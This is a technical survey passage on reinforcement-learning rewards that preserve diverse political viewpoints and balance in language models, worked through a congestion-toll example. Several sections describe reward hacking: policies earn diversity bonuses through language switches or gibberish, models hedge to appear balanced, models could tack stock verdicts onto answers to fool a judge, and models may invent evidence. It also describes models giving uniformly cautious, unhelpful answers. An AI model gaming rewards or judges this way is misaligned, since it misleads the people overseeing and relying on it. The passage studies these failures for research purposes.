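The symbol **1** equals one if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. If two answers are the same, the whole response earns nothing. The researchers also removed the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small.

They tried this on medical diagnosis, questions with missing information, and short programming tasks. On the programming tasks, they compared sets of three programs written in one response with three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. The sets contained an average of 1.35 correct programs, against 0.98 for the separate attempts, and used less than half as much text. Asking the single-answer model for three programs at once did not help, so the gain came from the training and not just the prompt.

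In diagnosis, the multi-answer model named about eight different conditions in 30 answers, compared with four for the single-answer model, but its first diagnosis was right less often (42% of the time instead of 50%). As the set of diagnoses grew from two to five, the share that were correct fell from 78% to 62%, although the total number of correct ones rose.

A program can check these answers because someone has already settled what counts as correct. It can check whether a diagnosis is on the patient's list or whether code passes its tests. No such list exists for whether it is fair to charge night staff a toll, because people disagree about which answers belong on it. Two diagnoses with different names count as different, but it is often unclear whether two objections to a toll are separate views or one view in different words. If a similarity model were used to identify repeats, taking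 away the whole reward for a repeat would severely penalize the policy for the similarity model's mistakes.

Counting distinct answers is difficult even in programming. Puri and colleagues give an example of a varied set of three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the programs use the same method, converting each number to text and comparing the lengths, and count as different only because they arrange the steps differently. The reward could not distinguish a new method from a rearranged version of the same one, and a count of perspectives can likewise reward a restated objection.

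Some claims in a public debate can be checked. For example, a forecast that the toll will reduce shops' sales by 5% can eventually be compared with their receipts. Puri and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence in each answer and loses reward when that confidence is too high or too low. This approach would suit a set of competing forecasts.

On questions of values, a designer can at least check whether people hold a view and give the reasons the answer attributes to them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a benchmark that takes its reference views from real online discussions. It splits the discussions into individual opinions, groups similar ones, and uses a judge model to identify which groups an answer represents. A designer could build training references the same way from the city's public meetings and local forums. A nurse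 who spoke at one of those meetings could then add the missing bus to the list, but a program would still have to determine whether the next speaker made the same point.

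## Rewarding a spread of viewpoints across answers

The council officer who tries out a questionnaire on a language model needs simulated residents who disagree. Scoring each answer alone won't produce them, since at β = 0.1 a 60% majority among raters becomes 98.3% of the model's answers. To keep more of the spread, researchers have either changed the training objective or made each answer's reward depend on the policy's other answers. Most of this work comes from mathematics and creative writing, where any good answer that differs from the rest is welcome. With opinions, the designer may also care what share of the answers expresses each view.

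### A separate weight for variety

The KL penalty uses one weight for two things, closeness to the reference model and the spread of the policy's own answers. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each its own weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\tau\,H(\pi)-\beta\,H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the reference model finds the policy's answers on average. With τ = β this is the ordinary objective. If a share *p*(*y*) of raters prefers each of two answers, the best policy is

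$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\tau}\;p(y)^{1/\tau}$$

At τ = 1 the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, so if the reference model is even-handed and the raters split 60–40, the policy's answers also split 60–40. The method also weakens the reference model's leaning. If that model supports the toll in 90% of its answers, with β = 0.1 and the same split among raters, the policy supports the toll in 99.8% of its answers under the ordinary objective and in 65% at τ = 1.

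The same exponent also weakens the reference model's bias toward good English. With β = 0.1 and τ = 1, if one answer is a million times less likely than another of equal reward under the reference model, it is only four times less likely under the trained model. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as they raised τ, and that the method worked best between τ = β and τ = 1. In the samples they publish, τ is twice β. At β = 0.1, that setting would turn the raters' 60–40 split into 88–12.

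In a test of the method on political opinions, models wrote 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, and a judge model rated each answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The stances varied more with τ at twice β than after ordinary preference training. Raising the ordinary model's sampling temperature to 1.4 produced about as much variation but often garbled the text. The new method's answers were more coherent, although one defended its position with what looks like an invented quotation attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon. The test measured only how much the stances varied, not whether they matched anyone's opinions.

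The entropy term also pays for variety of any kind, including a hundred wordings of the same case for the toll.

### Paying more for a rare answer

A more targeted approach is to give a higher reward to an answer whose meaning differs from the other answers to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Darling. A classifier trained on human judgements labels each pair of answers as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

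Suppose the policy writes three answers supporting the toll, each with a quality score of 0.8, and one opposing it with a score of 0.6. If the classifier sorts answers by side, each supporting answer differs from only one of the other three, so its reward is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The opposing answer differs from all three, so its reward is 0.6. Training then makes the opposing answer more probable, whereas a reward for quality alone would have made it less probable.

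On ordinary chat prompts, standard GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers Llama-3.1-8B gave on a novelty benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08. With Darling, the model gave 5.49 and also won more quality comparisons. Part of the gain came from not dividing by the group's standard deviation, since the model gave only 3.35 distinct answers when that step was included. When asked repeatedly where to shop for a wallet, a larger Llama model recommended Amazon four times out of four before training and named three different brands afterward.

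Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score answers in sets:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge model groups them by strategy.
2. The program forms every possible set of *n* answers. Each set's score is its average reward multiplied by the number of different strategies in it, divided by *n*.
3. Each set's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the sets. An answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

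When answers are scored in sets of three, the set of three supporting answers scores 0.27, and any set that includes the opposing answer scores 0.49. The opposing answer therefore becomes more likely.

Orney and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. Given many attempts per problem, it solved up to 20% more problems than after standard GRPO. They also tried adding a diversity bonus to each answer's reward, using the same judge to group the answers. The number of successful strategies stayed roughly flat with that bonus but rose steadily with set scoring. This favours their method, although the comparison changes two things at once, because their reward scores sets and multiplies while the bonus scores single answers and adds.

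Sinha and colleagues use a simpler correction called inverse probability scaling. As in their grid experiment, it divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. In the example, the reward for each supporting answer becomes 0.8/0.75, or 1.07, and the reward for the opposing answer becomes 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. In their idealised analysis, each outcome's probability can settle in proportion to its original reward, here 57% support and 43% opposition. They also report less collapse on a hypothesis benchmark and in molecule design.

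None of these three rewards is designed to match the city's 60–40 split. If the cases for and against are equally good, all three push the policy towards an even split. Inverse probability scaling would give 60–40 only if the rewards were in the ratio 3 to 2, and ratios between reward model scores aren't meaningful. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change a reward model's predictions, but it would change rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.6 and 1.4, and so change the split from 60–40 to about 53–47.

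A designer could instead keep the set procedure of Orney and colleagues, which works with any score that ignores the order of the answers, and score each set by how closely it matches the target. Small sets distort such a score. If the penalty is the squared difference between a set's share of support and the 60% target, the best policy with sets of three supports the toll 65% of the time, because a more lopsided policy produces sets that vary less.

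### When an irrelevant answer counts as diverse

An answer can also differ from the others because it is bad. Suppose three answers in a group argue for the toll and each scores 0.8. The table shows the advantage of the one answer that differs, before any division by the standard deviation. A positive advantage means that training makes the answer more probable.

| Reward | Case against the toll (quality 0.6) | History of the car (0.3) | Nonsense (0) |
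|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Darling | +0.25 | +0.03 | −0.20 |
| Poly-EPO, sets of three | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Inverse probability scaling | +1.00 | +0.10 | −0.80 |

All three diversity rewards score the history of the car above three good answers to the question. The problem gets worse in larger groups. Darling's chat experiments used groups of eight. In a group of that size, seven matching answers with a quality of 0.8 would earn only 0.11 each, so an outlier with a quality of 0.12 would score higher.

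Poly-EPO can reinforce even nonsense because Orney and colleagues designed it to keep a model trying a new way of solving a problem after its first attempts fail. That makes sense in mathematics, where a method that fails at first may work later and a program can check whether it has. An irrelevant or false answer about the toll won't become useful later, so training would only make it more common.

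Policies do exploit these loopholes. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the policy often earned the bonus on mathematics problems by changing language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The political test by Slocum and colleagues had a similar measurement problem. One high-temperature answer about class and nationality broke down into fragments of computer code, but the judge model recorded it as strong agreement, so the gibberish added to the measured range of political opinion.

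Extreme views are harder to filter out than gibberish. A fluent, well-organised demand that the city confiscate all private cars would differ from every other answer in the group, and a judge of general quality might score it highly. The designer therefore needs a separate check that the view in each answer is one some residents hold, or that it meets some other chosen standard of reasonableness.

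*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MODA, a method that gives an answer no credit for diversity if its quality score falls below a threshold. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the threshold is set somewhat above the lowest score. MODA also penalises excessive length, changes of language and faulty formatting. A version trained without the quality terms produced the most diverse answers, but its accuracy on general tests collapsed when the researchers prompted it for varied answers. The threshold would probably exclude an off-topic answer, such as a history of the car, if the original model usually stayed on topic, but it would not exclude an eloquent extremist answer.

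### A role for each answer

To get varied answers, MODA assigns the model one of six numbered roles with a bare instruction such as "You are role 3". Each role answers the same prompt, and an answer that passes the gate gets a higher reward the further its embedding is from the nearest of the other five. Using the nearest answer prevents five near-copies from being rewarded for their distance from one outlier. The roles have no described personality, so the differences between them have to develop during training. Hand-written personas, such as an "innovative thinker", produced smaller gains.

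Without a role, the model answers in its normal way, so the developer of a general assistant can ask for a spread only when a question calls for one. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised the average distance between its answers to open-ended prompts from 0.13 to 0.48, and its average accuracy without roles on seven general tests rose from 63% to 73%. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. But diversity hardly changed on a task of proposing future research papers, and quality on one creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in a version of the model that reasons before answering.

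In one published example, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, and it chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six trained roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained the word "night", and some of the books are doubtful answers to the question. An embedding distance can't detect such a pattern. Like other embedding measures, it may also undervalue real disagreement, so a role could gain more reward by changing the subject than by disagreeing.

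### Setting the proportions directly

Dierking and colleagues start from the proportions. For each prompt, the developer chooses a target distribution *q* over perspectives, such as 60% for the toll and 40% against. Let $p_\pi(s)$ be the share of the policy's answers that express perspective *s*. Training then maximises the usual objective under a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

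The tolerance ε sets how far the policy's mix of perspectives may drift from the target. In practice it is easier to subtract a second penalty, $\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$, and for every tolerance strict enough to matter some weight κ gives the same best policy. (Dierking and colleagues use the inverses of both weights, so their β is large when the penalty is weak.) If $p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)$ is the share of perspective *s* under the best policy without a target, its new share is

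$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\beta}$$

For the toll, the split without a target is 98.3 to 1.7. At α = 0.5, support gets a weight of √(0.983 × 0.6), or 0.768, and opposition gets √(0.017 × 0.4), or 0.082. Dividing each by their sum gives about 90 to 10. An ordinary average of the two distributions would have given 79 to 21, but this formula multiplies shares, so a view that starts out very rare stays rare unless α is close to 1. With β = 0.1:

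| Weight of the target, κ | α | Support to opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.3 to 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 90.3 to 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 68.4 to 31.6 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 60.9 to 39.1 |

A companion theorem describes what happens to individual answers:

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y)\,\frac{p^*(s)}{p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)}\qquad\text{where } y \text{ expresses perspective } s$$

The probability of every answer with the same perspective is multiplied by the same number. In the 90–10 case, each speech against the toll becomes 5.7 times as likely and each speech for it about 8% less likely. Relative probabilities within each side don't change, so if one speech against the toll was twice as likely as another, it still is.

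The derivation of the ideal policy showed that maximising the ordinary objective is the same as minimising the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and the proof relies on this. The distance has two parts, one for the shares of the perspectives and one for the mix of answers within each perspective. The target restricts only the shares, so the best policy leaves the second part at zero.

This is attractive because a developer can give the minority view its share of answers without promoting badly written ones. But answers on the same side still converge on one argument. If the general objection to charging for a public street scores slightly higher than the night staff's complaint, nearly all the opposing answers may make the general objection. A developer who wants both objections to appear would have to list them as separate perspectives, with a target for each.

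The target also limits the damage from a weak KL penalty. As β approaches zero with κ fixed, the odds between two perspectives approach the target odds multiplied by exp(Δ/κ), where Δ is the gap between the highest rewards available on each side. With κ = 1, target odds of 1.5 and the same gap of 0.405 as before, the odds approach 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a split of about 69 to 31, whereas ordinary training would eliminate the minority view. With κ = 0.1, the minority view would still fall to about 1%.

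### From the theorem to a trained model

The formula requires the exact share of every perspective for every prompt, and nobody can calculate that for a language model. Stance-distribution matching, the practical version, estimates it with judge models. One judge decides from the question whether it concerns a chosen dimension, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. Another places each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two ends. A running tally, covering roughly the last 256 answers, gives the estimated share $\hat p(s)$ of each score, and an answer with score *s* earns an extra

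$$\kappa\,\big[\ln q(s)-\ln \hat p(s)\big]$$

If nine in ten recent answers support the toll and the target is 60–40, then at κ = 1 an opposing answer earns ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, and a supporting one loses 0.41. The judge can also reject an answer as malformed, for example if it is a refusal, off topic, incoherent or generic. A rejected answer gets less of this credit than any usable answer could, which blocks some of the shortcuts in the earlier table. Rejecting generic answers is especially useful against templates, if the judge identifies them well.

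Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs, both using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and open-ended versions of the everyday dilemmas from their work on steerability. In each run, a reward model favoured one end of one cultural dimension, while the target for a second dimension was to have half the answers on each side and none at the neutral midpoint.

| | Target on attitudes to hierarchy | Target on individualism |
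|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the target | 0.58 → 0.24 | 1.12 → 0.67 |
| Rewarded side's share on the other dimension | 43% → 97% | 82% → 91% |

In the first run, answers about hierarchy started out clustered at one end of the scale and ended up in two groups, as the target required. In the second run, most of the gain came from neutral answers falling from 24% to 14%. Many questions about individualism also concerned the rewarded dimension, so the reward and the target conflicted.

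The results show that a reward and a target can work together, but they are far from a working method for political questions. The same judge scored the answers in training and measured the improvement, so the policy may have learned some of the judge's quirks. The theorem doesn't cover the estimates and shortcuts used in training. The researchers also didn't test whether the models could still argue either side on request. The dimension without a target collapsed as usual, so the method protects only the disagreements a developer has thought to list.

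Even so, this is more direct evidence about viewpoints than most of the alternatives have.

| Method | Tests on viewpoints | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | 60 political statements | Chat, mathematics, multiple-choice questions |
| Darling | None in the main experiments | Chat, creative writing, mathematics |
| Poly-EPO | None | Mathematics, synthetic tasks |
| Inverse probability scaling | None | Grids, hypotheses, molecules |
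| MODA | None | Scientific ideas, creative writing, general ability |
| Stance-distribution matching | Everyday value dilemmas | None |

### Sixty–forty on each question, or overall?

Stance-distribution matching pools its tally across all the questions that concern a dimension. Dierking and colleagues consider this arguably more natural than setting a target for each prompt, because they think perspectives need to appear in the right proportions across the relevant questions when the model is in use. They also argue that a target for each prompt would make the model vary its stance when someone repeats a request.

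They also point out that a policy that meets the target on every question meets it overall, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose the target for ten questions about public charges is 60% support. The policy could always support six of the charges, including those for the toll and plastic bags, and always oppose the other four. It would meet the overall target exactly, but nobody who asked about the toll would ever receive a case against it. The reward would probably determine which charges the policy supported.

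This would be useless to the council officer, whose survey needs the right split on each question. A city that divides 60–40 over the toll may divide 85–15 over plastic bags, so a single target pooled across all charges would be wrong for both. Distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues define it, applies to each question separately, and a pooled target would satisfy it only by coincidence.

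The case for pooling answers is mostly practical. With eight answers to one prompt, the estimated share that support a position has a standard error of about 17 percentage points when the true share is 60%. With 256 answers, the standard error is about 3 points. A reasonable compromise would be to pool answers to different wordings of the same question and keep a separate tally for each question across training steps. Older answers would come from an outdated version of the model, but all the answers in a tally would address the same question, such as the toll.

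### Asking for several answers at once

A developer can avoid most of this complexity by changing the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling in the same paper that describes typicality bias. In this method, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. The officer might ask for five replies that residents could give about the toll, and how likely each one is. A program can then pick among them at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

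Current models often describe a distribution of views correctly but can't sample from it. This method avoids that problem by making the random choice outside the model. If the model gives the opposing view a 40% probability on a question, its answers to that question will take that view 40% of the time. The result depends on whether the stated probabilities are accurate and whether the list includes the less obvious views. For example, the night staff's complaint may be missing from the list just as it is missing from ordinary answers.

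Evidence on a closely related technique suggests that prompting recovers only part of the variety lost in post-training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models for several different stories in one conversation, without asking for probabilities. The stories varied more in setting, genre and similar features than stories requested one at a time, but less than stories from the same models before post-training. The test used fiction, and asking for a list of opinions might recover more or less of the lost variety.

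Springer and colleagues instead try to prevent the loss of diversity. They label pretraining documents with short notes on topic and other features, so that the model learns to write a note before the text. During fine-tuning, the model learns how to respond to a given note but gets no training on which note to choose, so its choice of subject stays as varied as before. In one test on stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity. The method requires control over pretraining, which few designers have. But a diversity reward can reinforce only the views that a model still produces, so preserving variety this way would make every reward in this section easier to use.

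### What one reader gets

Even if these rewards work well, a resident who asks about the toll once reads only one side's case, and she may not learn from it that the model would have argued the opposite to her neighbour. The spread may still benefit the city, because if a chatbot persuades people, one that always supports the toll pushes thousands of residents the same way, whereas the influence of one that splits its answers 60–40 partly cancels out. Developers therefore have a reason to care about the spread, even though it does little to help an individual resident decide.

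She would benefit from seeing more than one answer. If the policy argues one side 60% of the time and the other 40%, two answers include both sides 48% of the time, three answers 72%, and five answers 91%. An application could show her several answers side by side, or have a model combine them into one, an option that *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions for its numbered roles. Like any other survey of the debate, the combined answer might replace a specific detail, such as the night nurse's missing bus, with a vague phrase like "a burden on some groups".

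## Rewarding balance without rewarding evasion

A vague survey of the toll debate is also hard to accuse of bias. A model trained to be politically balanced could therefore score well by mentioning both sides, hedging every claim and concluding nothing, which is a form of reward hacking. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Political Consistency Training, which tries to prevent this by rewarding balance and substance together.

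### Comparing answers about opposing subjects

Phan and colleagues treat bias as inconsistency. By their definition, a harsh answer about one side shows bias only if the model answers gently about the other. In their opening example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when it criticised Christianity. Given the same question about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead. A reader who saw only one of these answers could easily find it reasonable.

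Their test pairs 50 subjects associated with the left with counterparts on the right, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Prompts in five wordings ask how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. A pair about the toll might be "Tell me how bad congestion charges are" and "Tell me how bad free use of the roads is". Judge models then produce two scores:

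- **Sentiment consistency.** The judge reads both answers together and looks for differences in treatment, guided by a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective evidence, and hedges on one side only. It decides whether the pair contains no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- **Helpfulness consistency.** The judge reads each answer alone and decides how fully it does what the user asked, with specific evidence.

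Each score detects a shortcut that the other would miss. A uniformly cautious model gives both prompts the stock answer, so it treats the two sides alike but is unhelpful to both. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, came closest to this pattern, with the highest sentiment consistency (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness consistency (24.4%) of the commercial models tested.

The other shortcut is to adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. Phan and colleagues expect such a model to score high on helpfulness and low on sentiment, because each answer manipulates the reader in the direction the user chose. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their definition of bias. A model that wrote equally misleading propaganda for both sides would be consistent, so the sentiment judge would detect no asymmetry.

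### Two kinds of training prompt

The training topics come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model reduced about a thousand entries to roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in Western politics. The researchers then wrote two kinds of prompt and gave each kind its own reward.

Prompts of the first kind are requests for one side, such as "Tell me how bad congestion charges are". A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, and the program converts the score into a reward.

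| Answer to a one-sided request | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incoherent or off topic | −4 |
| Refuses, or offers both sides with no substance | −2 |
| Mostly hedging | −1 |
| On topic but without specific evidence | −0.5 |
| Substantive, with specific evidence | +1 |
| The same, in a measured tone and aware of strong opposing views | +2 |

Under the judge's instructions, one warning sign that an answer lacks substance is that it could apply to almost any topic with a few words changed. This should catch the stock answer about the toll.

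During training, the judge scores each answer alone and, despite the method's name, never compares two answers about opposing subjects. Consistency has to come from applying the same rule to requests from the left and the right. A policy that helps only one side will lose reward whenever a prompt favours the other.

The second kind of prompt is open, such as "Tell me about congestion charges", and the reward is for balance. To anchor the judge's scale, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, write two answers for each topic. They told it to write one as a secret left-wing activist who wants to seem neutral and the other as a secret right-wing activist who wants the same, and to avoid false claims in both. The judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates the policy's answer from 1 (as slanted as the left-wing answer) to 5 (as slanted as the right-wing answer), and the reward is highest at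 3.

The same judge scores the answer's substance. An answer gets 0 if it is broken or lists facts and opinions without evaluating them, 1 if it has real detail but a vacuous conclusion such as "this is a complex issue", and 2 if it reaches a genuine conclusion supported by specific evidence.

### Why multiply?

For open prompts, the reward is the product of the two converted scores:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{bias}}(y)\times r_{\text{substance}}(y)$$

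The bias factor is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slightly slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The substance factor is 0, 1 or 3. The table shows the reward, which is the product of the two factors, followed by what the reward would have been if the researchers had added them.

| | No evaluation (0) | Fence-sitting (1) | Substantive (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced (4)** | 0 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 7 |
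| **Slightly slanted (2)** | 0 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 6 / 5 |
| **Strongly slanted (1)** | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 4 |

A balanced but noncommittal answer earns 4 × 1 = 4. A slightly slanted but substantive one earns 2 × 3 = 6, and an answer that is both balanced and substantive earns 4 × 3 = 12. The stock answer about the toll would probably count as having no evaluation and so earn nothing, however balanced it was.

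A sum would also rank the balanced, substantive answer highest, so a policy that could write one every time would learn the same behavior under either reward. The rewards differ while the policy is still learning. Suppose it usually writes balanced, fence-sitting answers about the toll, and tends to lean slightly to one side when it attempts a conclusion. Attempting one raises its reward from 4 to 6 under the product but leaves it at 5 under the sum, so the sum provides no incentive to try.

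The difference is clearer with GRPO. Suppose a group contains the stock answer, a balanced but noncommittal answer, a slightly slanted noncommittal answer, and a slightly slanted substantive answer.

| Answer | Advantage with the product | Advantage with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Stock answer | −1.34 | −0.30 |
| Balanced, fence-sitting | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| Slightly slanted, fence-sitting | −0.45 | −1.51 |
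| Slightly slanted, substantive | +1.34 | +0.90 |

If the reward is the sum, training reinforces the balanced but noncommittal answer as strongly as the substantive one, whereas using the product reinforces the substantive answer three times as strongly as the noncommittal one.

No single weight *w* on substance would make a sum reproduce both of the following rankings from the product. The product ranks a balanced fence-sitter above a strongly slanted but substantive answer, and a sum does so only if 4 + *w* > 1 + 3*w*, so *w* must be below 1.5. The product also ranks any fence-sitter, even a strongly slanted one, above a balanced answer with no evaluation. For a sum, that requires 1 + *w* > 4, so *w* must be above 3. A simple gate that gives no reward to empty answers would provide much of the same protection as the product, because the zero in the substance score stops balance from earning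 credit by itself.

Multiplication also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge mistakes a fence-sitting conclusion for a genuine one, a balanced answer's reward triples from 4 to 12. The model being trained could try to exploit this by ending every answer with a stock verdict, such as "on balance, the policy is a qualified success".

More basically, the judge's instructions don't make clear what counts as a conclusion. The answer about the night staff explains that exempting them would meet one group's objection but not another's. It doesn't say whether the city should adopt the toll, and many people would want a model to stop there on a question of values. The instructions accept a nuanced or qualified verdict but require the answer to commit to a judgement, so this answer could earn 12 or only 4, depending on how strictly the judge reads them. A designer who wants models to withhold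 verdicts on value questions should change the instructions to reward explaining what the disagreement depends on.

### What the training achieved

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with GRPO on about 500 prompts of each kind. Its scores on both measures rose well above those of larger commercial models.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
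| Qwen3-14B, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with a system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

These scores come from GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training. Three other judge models also ranked the trained Qwen first on the average of the two measures, although its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5% depending on the judge. Two of the five wordings in the test closely match the training prompts, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity. But scores rose about as much for "Argue that", which was not a training prompt. Its sentiment score rose from 20.2% to 60.5% and its helpfulness score from 57.2% to 96.1%.

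The sentiment result still shows a lot of asymmetry. A model would score about 50% if the judge found slight bias in every pair. The training and test judges also use the same list of techniques, so the test partly measures how well the model learned that list.

Phan and colleagues argue that both rewards are necessary because training on sentiment alone makes a model uniformly cautious, and training on helpfulness alone makes it agree uncritically with the prompt. This is plausible, but the paper's text and tables give no scores for a model trained on either reward alone, and no comparison between multiplying the rewards and adding them. The results are good evidence that the whole method works on the paper's own test, but much weaker evidence about which parts are needed.

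The last row of the table shows the effect of instructions without training. Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt, a set of instructions the model sees before every conversation in its app. It tells the model to present the best case for almost any position on request, and to end with opposing perspectives or disputes about the facts. When the researchers added these instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose by 11.5 points and helpfulness consistency fell by 11.9, so the average hardly changed.

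They conclude that prompting alone doesn't remove covert bias. That is fair for this prompt, but the result is partly built into the test, because the helpfulness judge lowers the score of answers that discuss opposing views at length, and the prompt asks the model to add such views. Someone who thinks a one-sided essay should come with the other side's best reply might count the same change as an improvement.

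### Who decides where the middle is?

A reward for landing between two anchors depends on where the anchors are. If the left anchor sits at −4 and the right anchor at +8 on a scale of political slant where zero is neutral, the midpoint is +2, and training would teach the policy to treat a right-leaning answer as balanced.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on asymmetric anchors would inherit the asymmetry. They checked four models as possible sources of anchors. GPT-5.5 was a poor one, since 55.4% of its pairs differed only faintly or not at all. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.6% of the pairs differed enough to be usable, and almost none leaned the wrong way. This shows that the anchors point in opposite directions, but not that they are equally far from neutral. Using Gemini as the judge as well could hide a shared error, because the same model would write the anchors and score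 responses against them. The researchers suggest trying anchors that people write and label, which would be a useful check.

A single left-right scale also leaves out much of a debate like the one about the toll. The night staff's objection, that the charge is unfair to low-paid workers, sounds left-wing, and the objection to paying for a public street sounds right-wing. An answer with only these two objections could score exactly in the middle even though everyone in it opposes the toll. The bias score would not show that the Mill Street parents were missing.

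A related problem is that some of the test's pairs compare unlike things. One sets systemic racism against rugged individualism, although the first is a claim about how society works and the second is an ideal. Another sets empathy against logic. Honest answers about such different things may well differ in tone and hedging, and the judge could record the difference as bias.

Even with perfect anchors, the midpoint suits only disputes over values. On a factual question, it can fall between a true statement and a misleading one. The method has no separate reward for accuracy. The judges look for dates, statistics and quotations but are not instructed to check whether these are correct, so a policy might learn to invent them.

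The researchers also found that training changed the model's own policy preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of proposals for the US government and placed the results on a scale derived from simulated politicians, where Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is at −11.6 and Ted Cruz is at +10.6. Training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. They suggest developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before making recommendations. For the toll, such an assembly might support the charge with an exemption for night workers, which isn't halfway between left and right.

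### What Anthropic and OpenAI train and measure

Developers of commercial models have published less about their rewards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of written traits. These traits include trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and discussing different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides.

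A model could satisfy both traits by saying very little. But Anthropic also says Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and support. The stock answer about the toll would fail this standard, which is called the Ideological Turing Test. Anthropic calls its process experimental and has published examples of the traits, but not how much each one counts in the reward.

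To measure the result, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political sides, such as asking for a persuasive essay about healthcare. A grader model scores even-handedness, meaning whether both answers engage with the request and offer similar depth and evidence. It also measures how often the tested model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing perspectives.

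In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October, its Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models had reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own mirror prompts. An outside judge found the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs, which is consistent with the 99% score, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

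With scores this high, the test can hardly tell new models apart. It also measures something much narrower than the absence of slant. Phan and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a score of 90% on the same public set of prompts, perhaps because their setup differed from Anthropic's, yet the same model scored 39.3% on sentiment consistency. Two answers can have similar depth and evidence and still differ in loaded words or in which claims they hedge. The trained Qwen rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test. This is useful outside evidence that it became more willing to help both sides, but it doesn't show that its framing became fairer.

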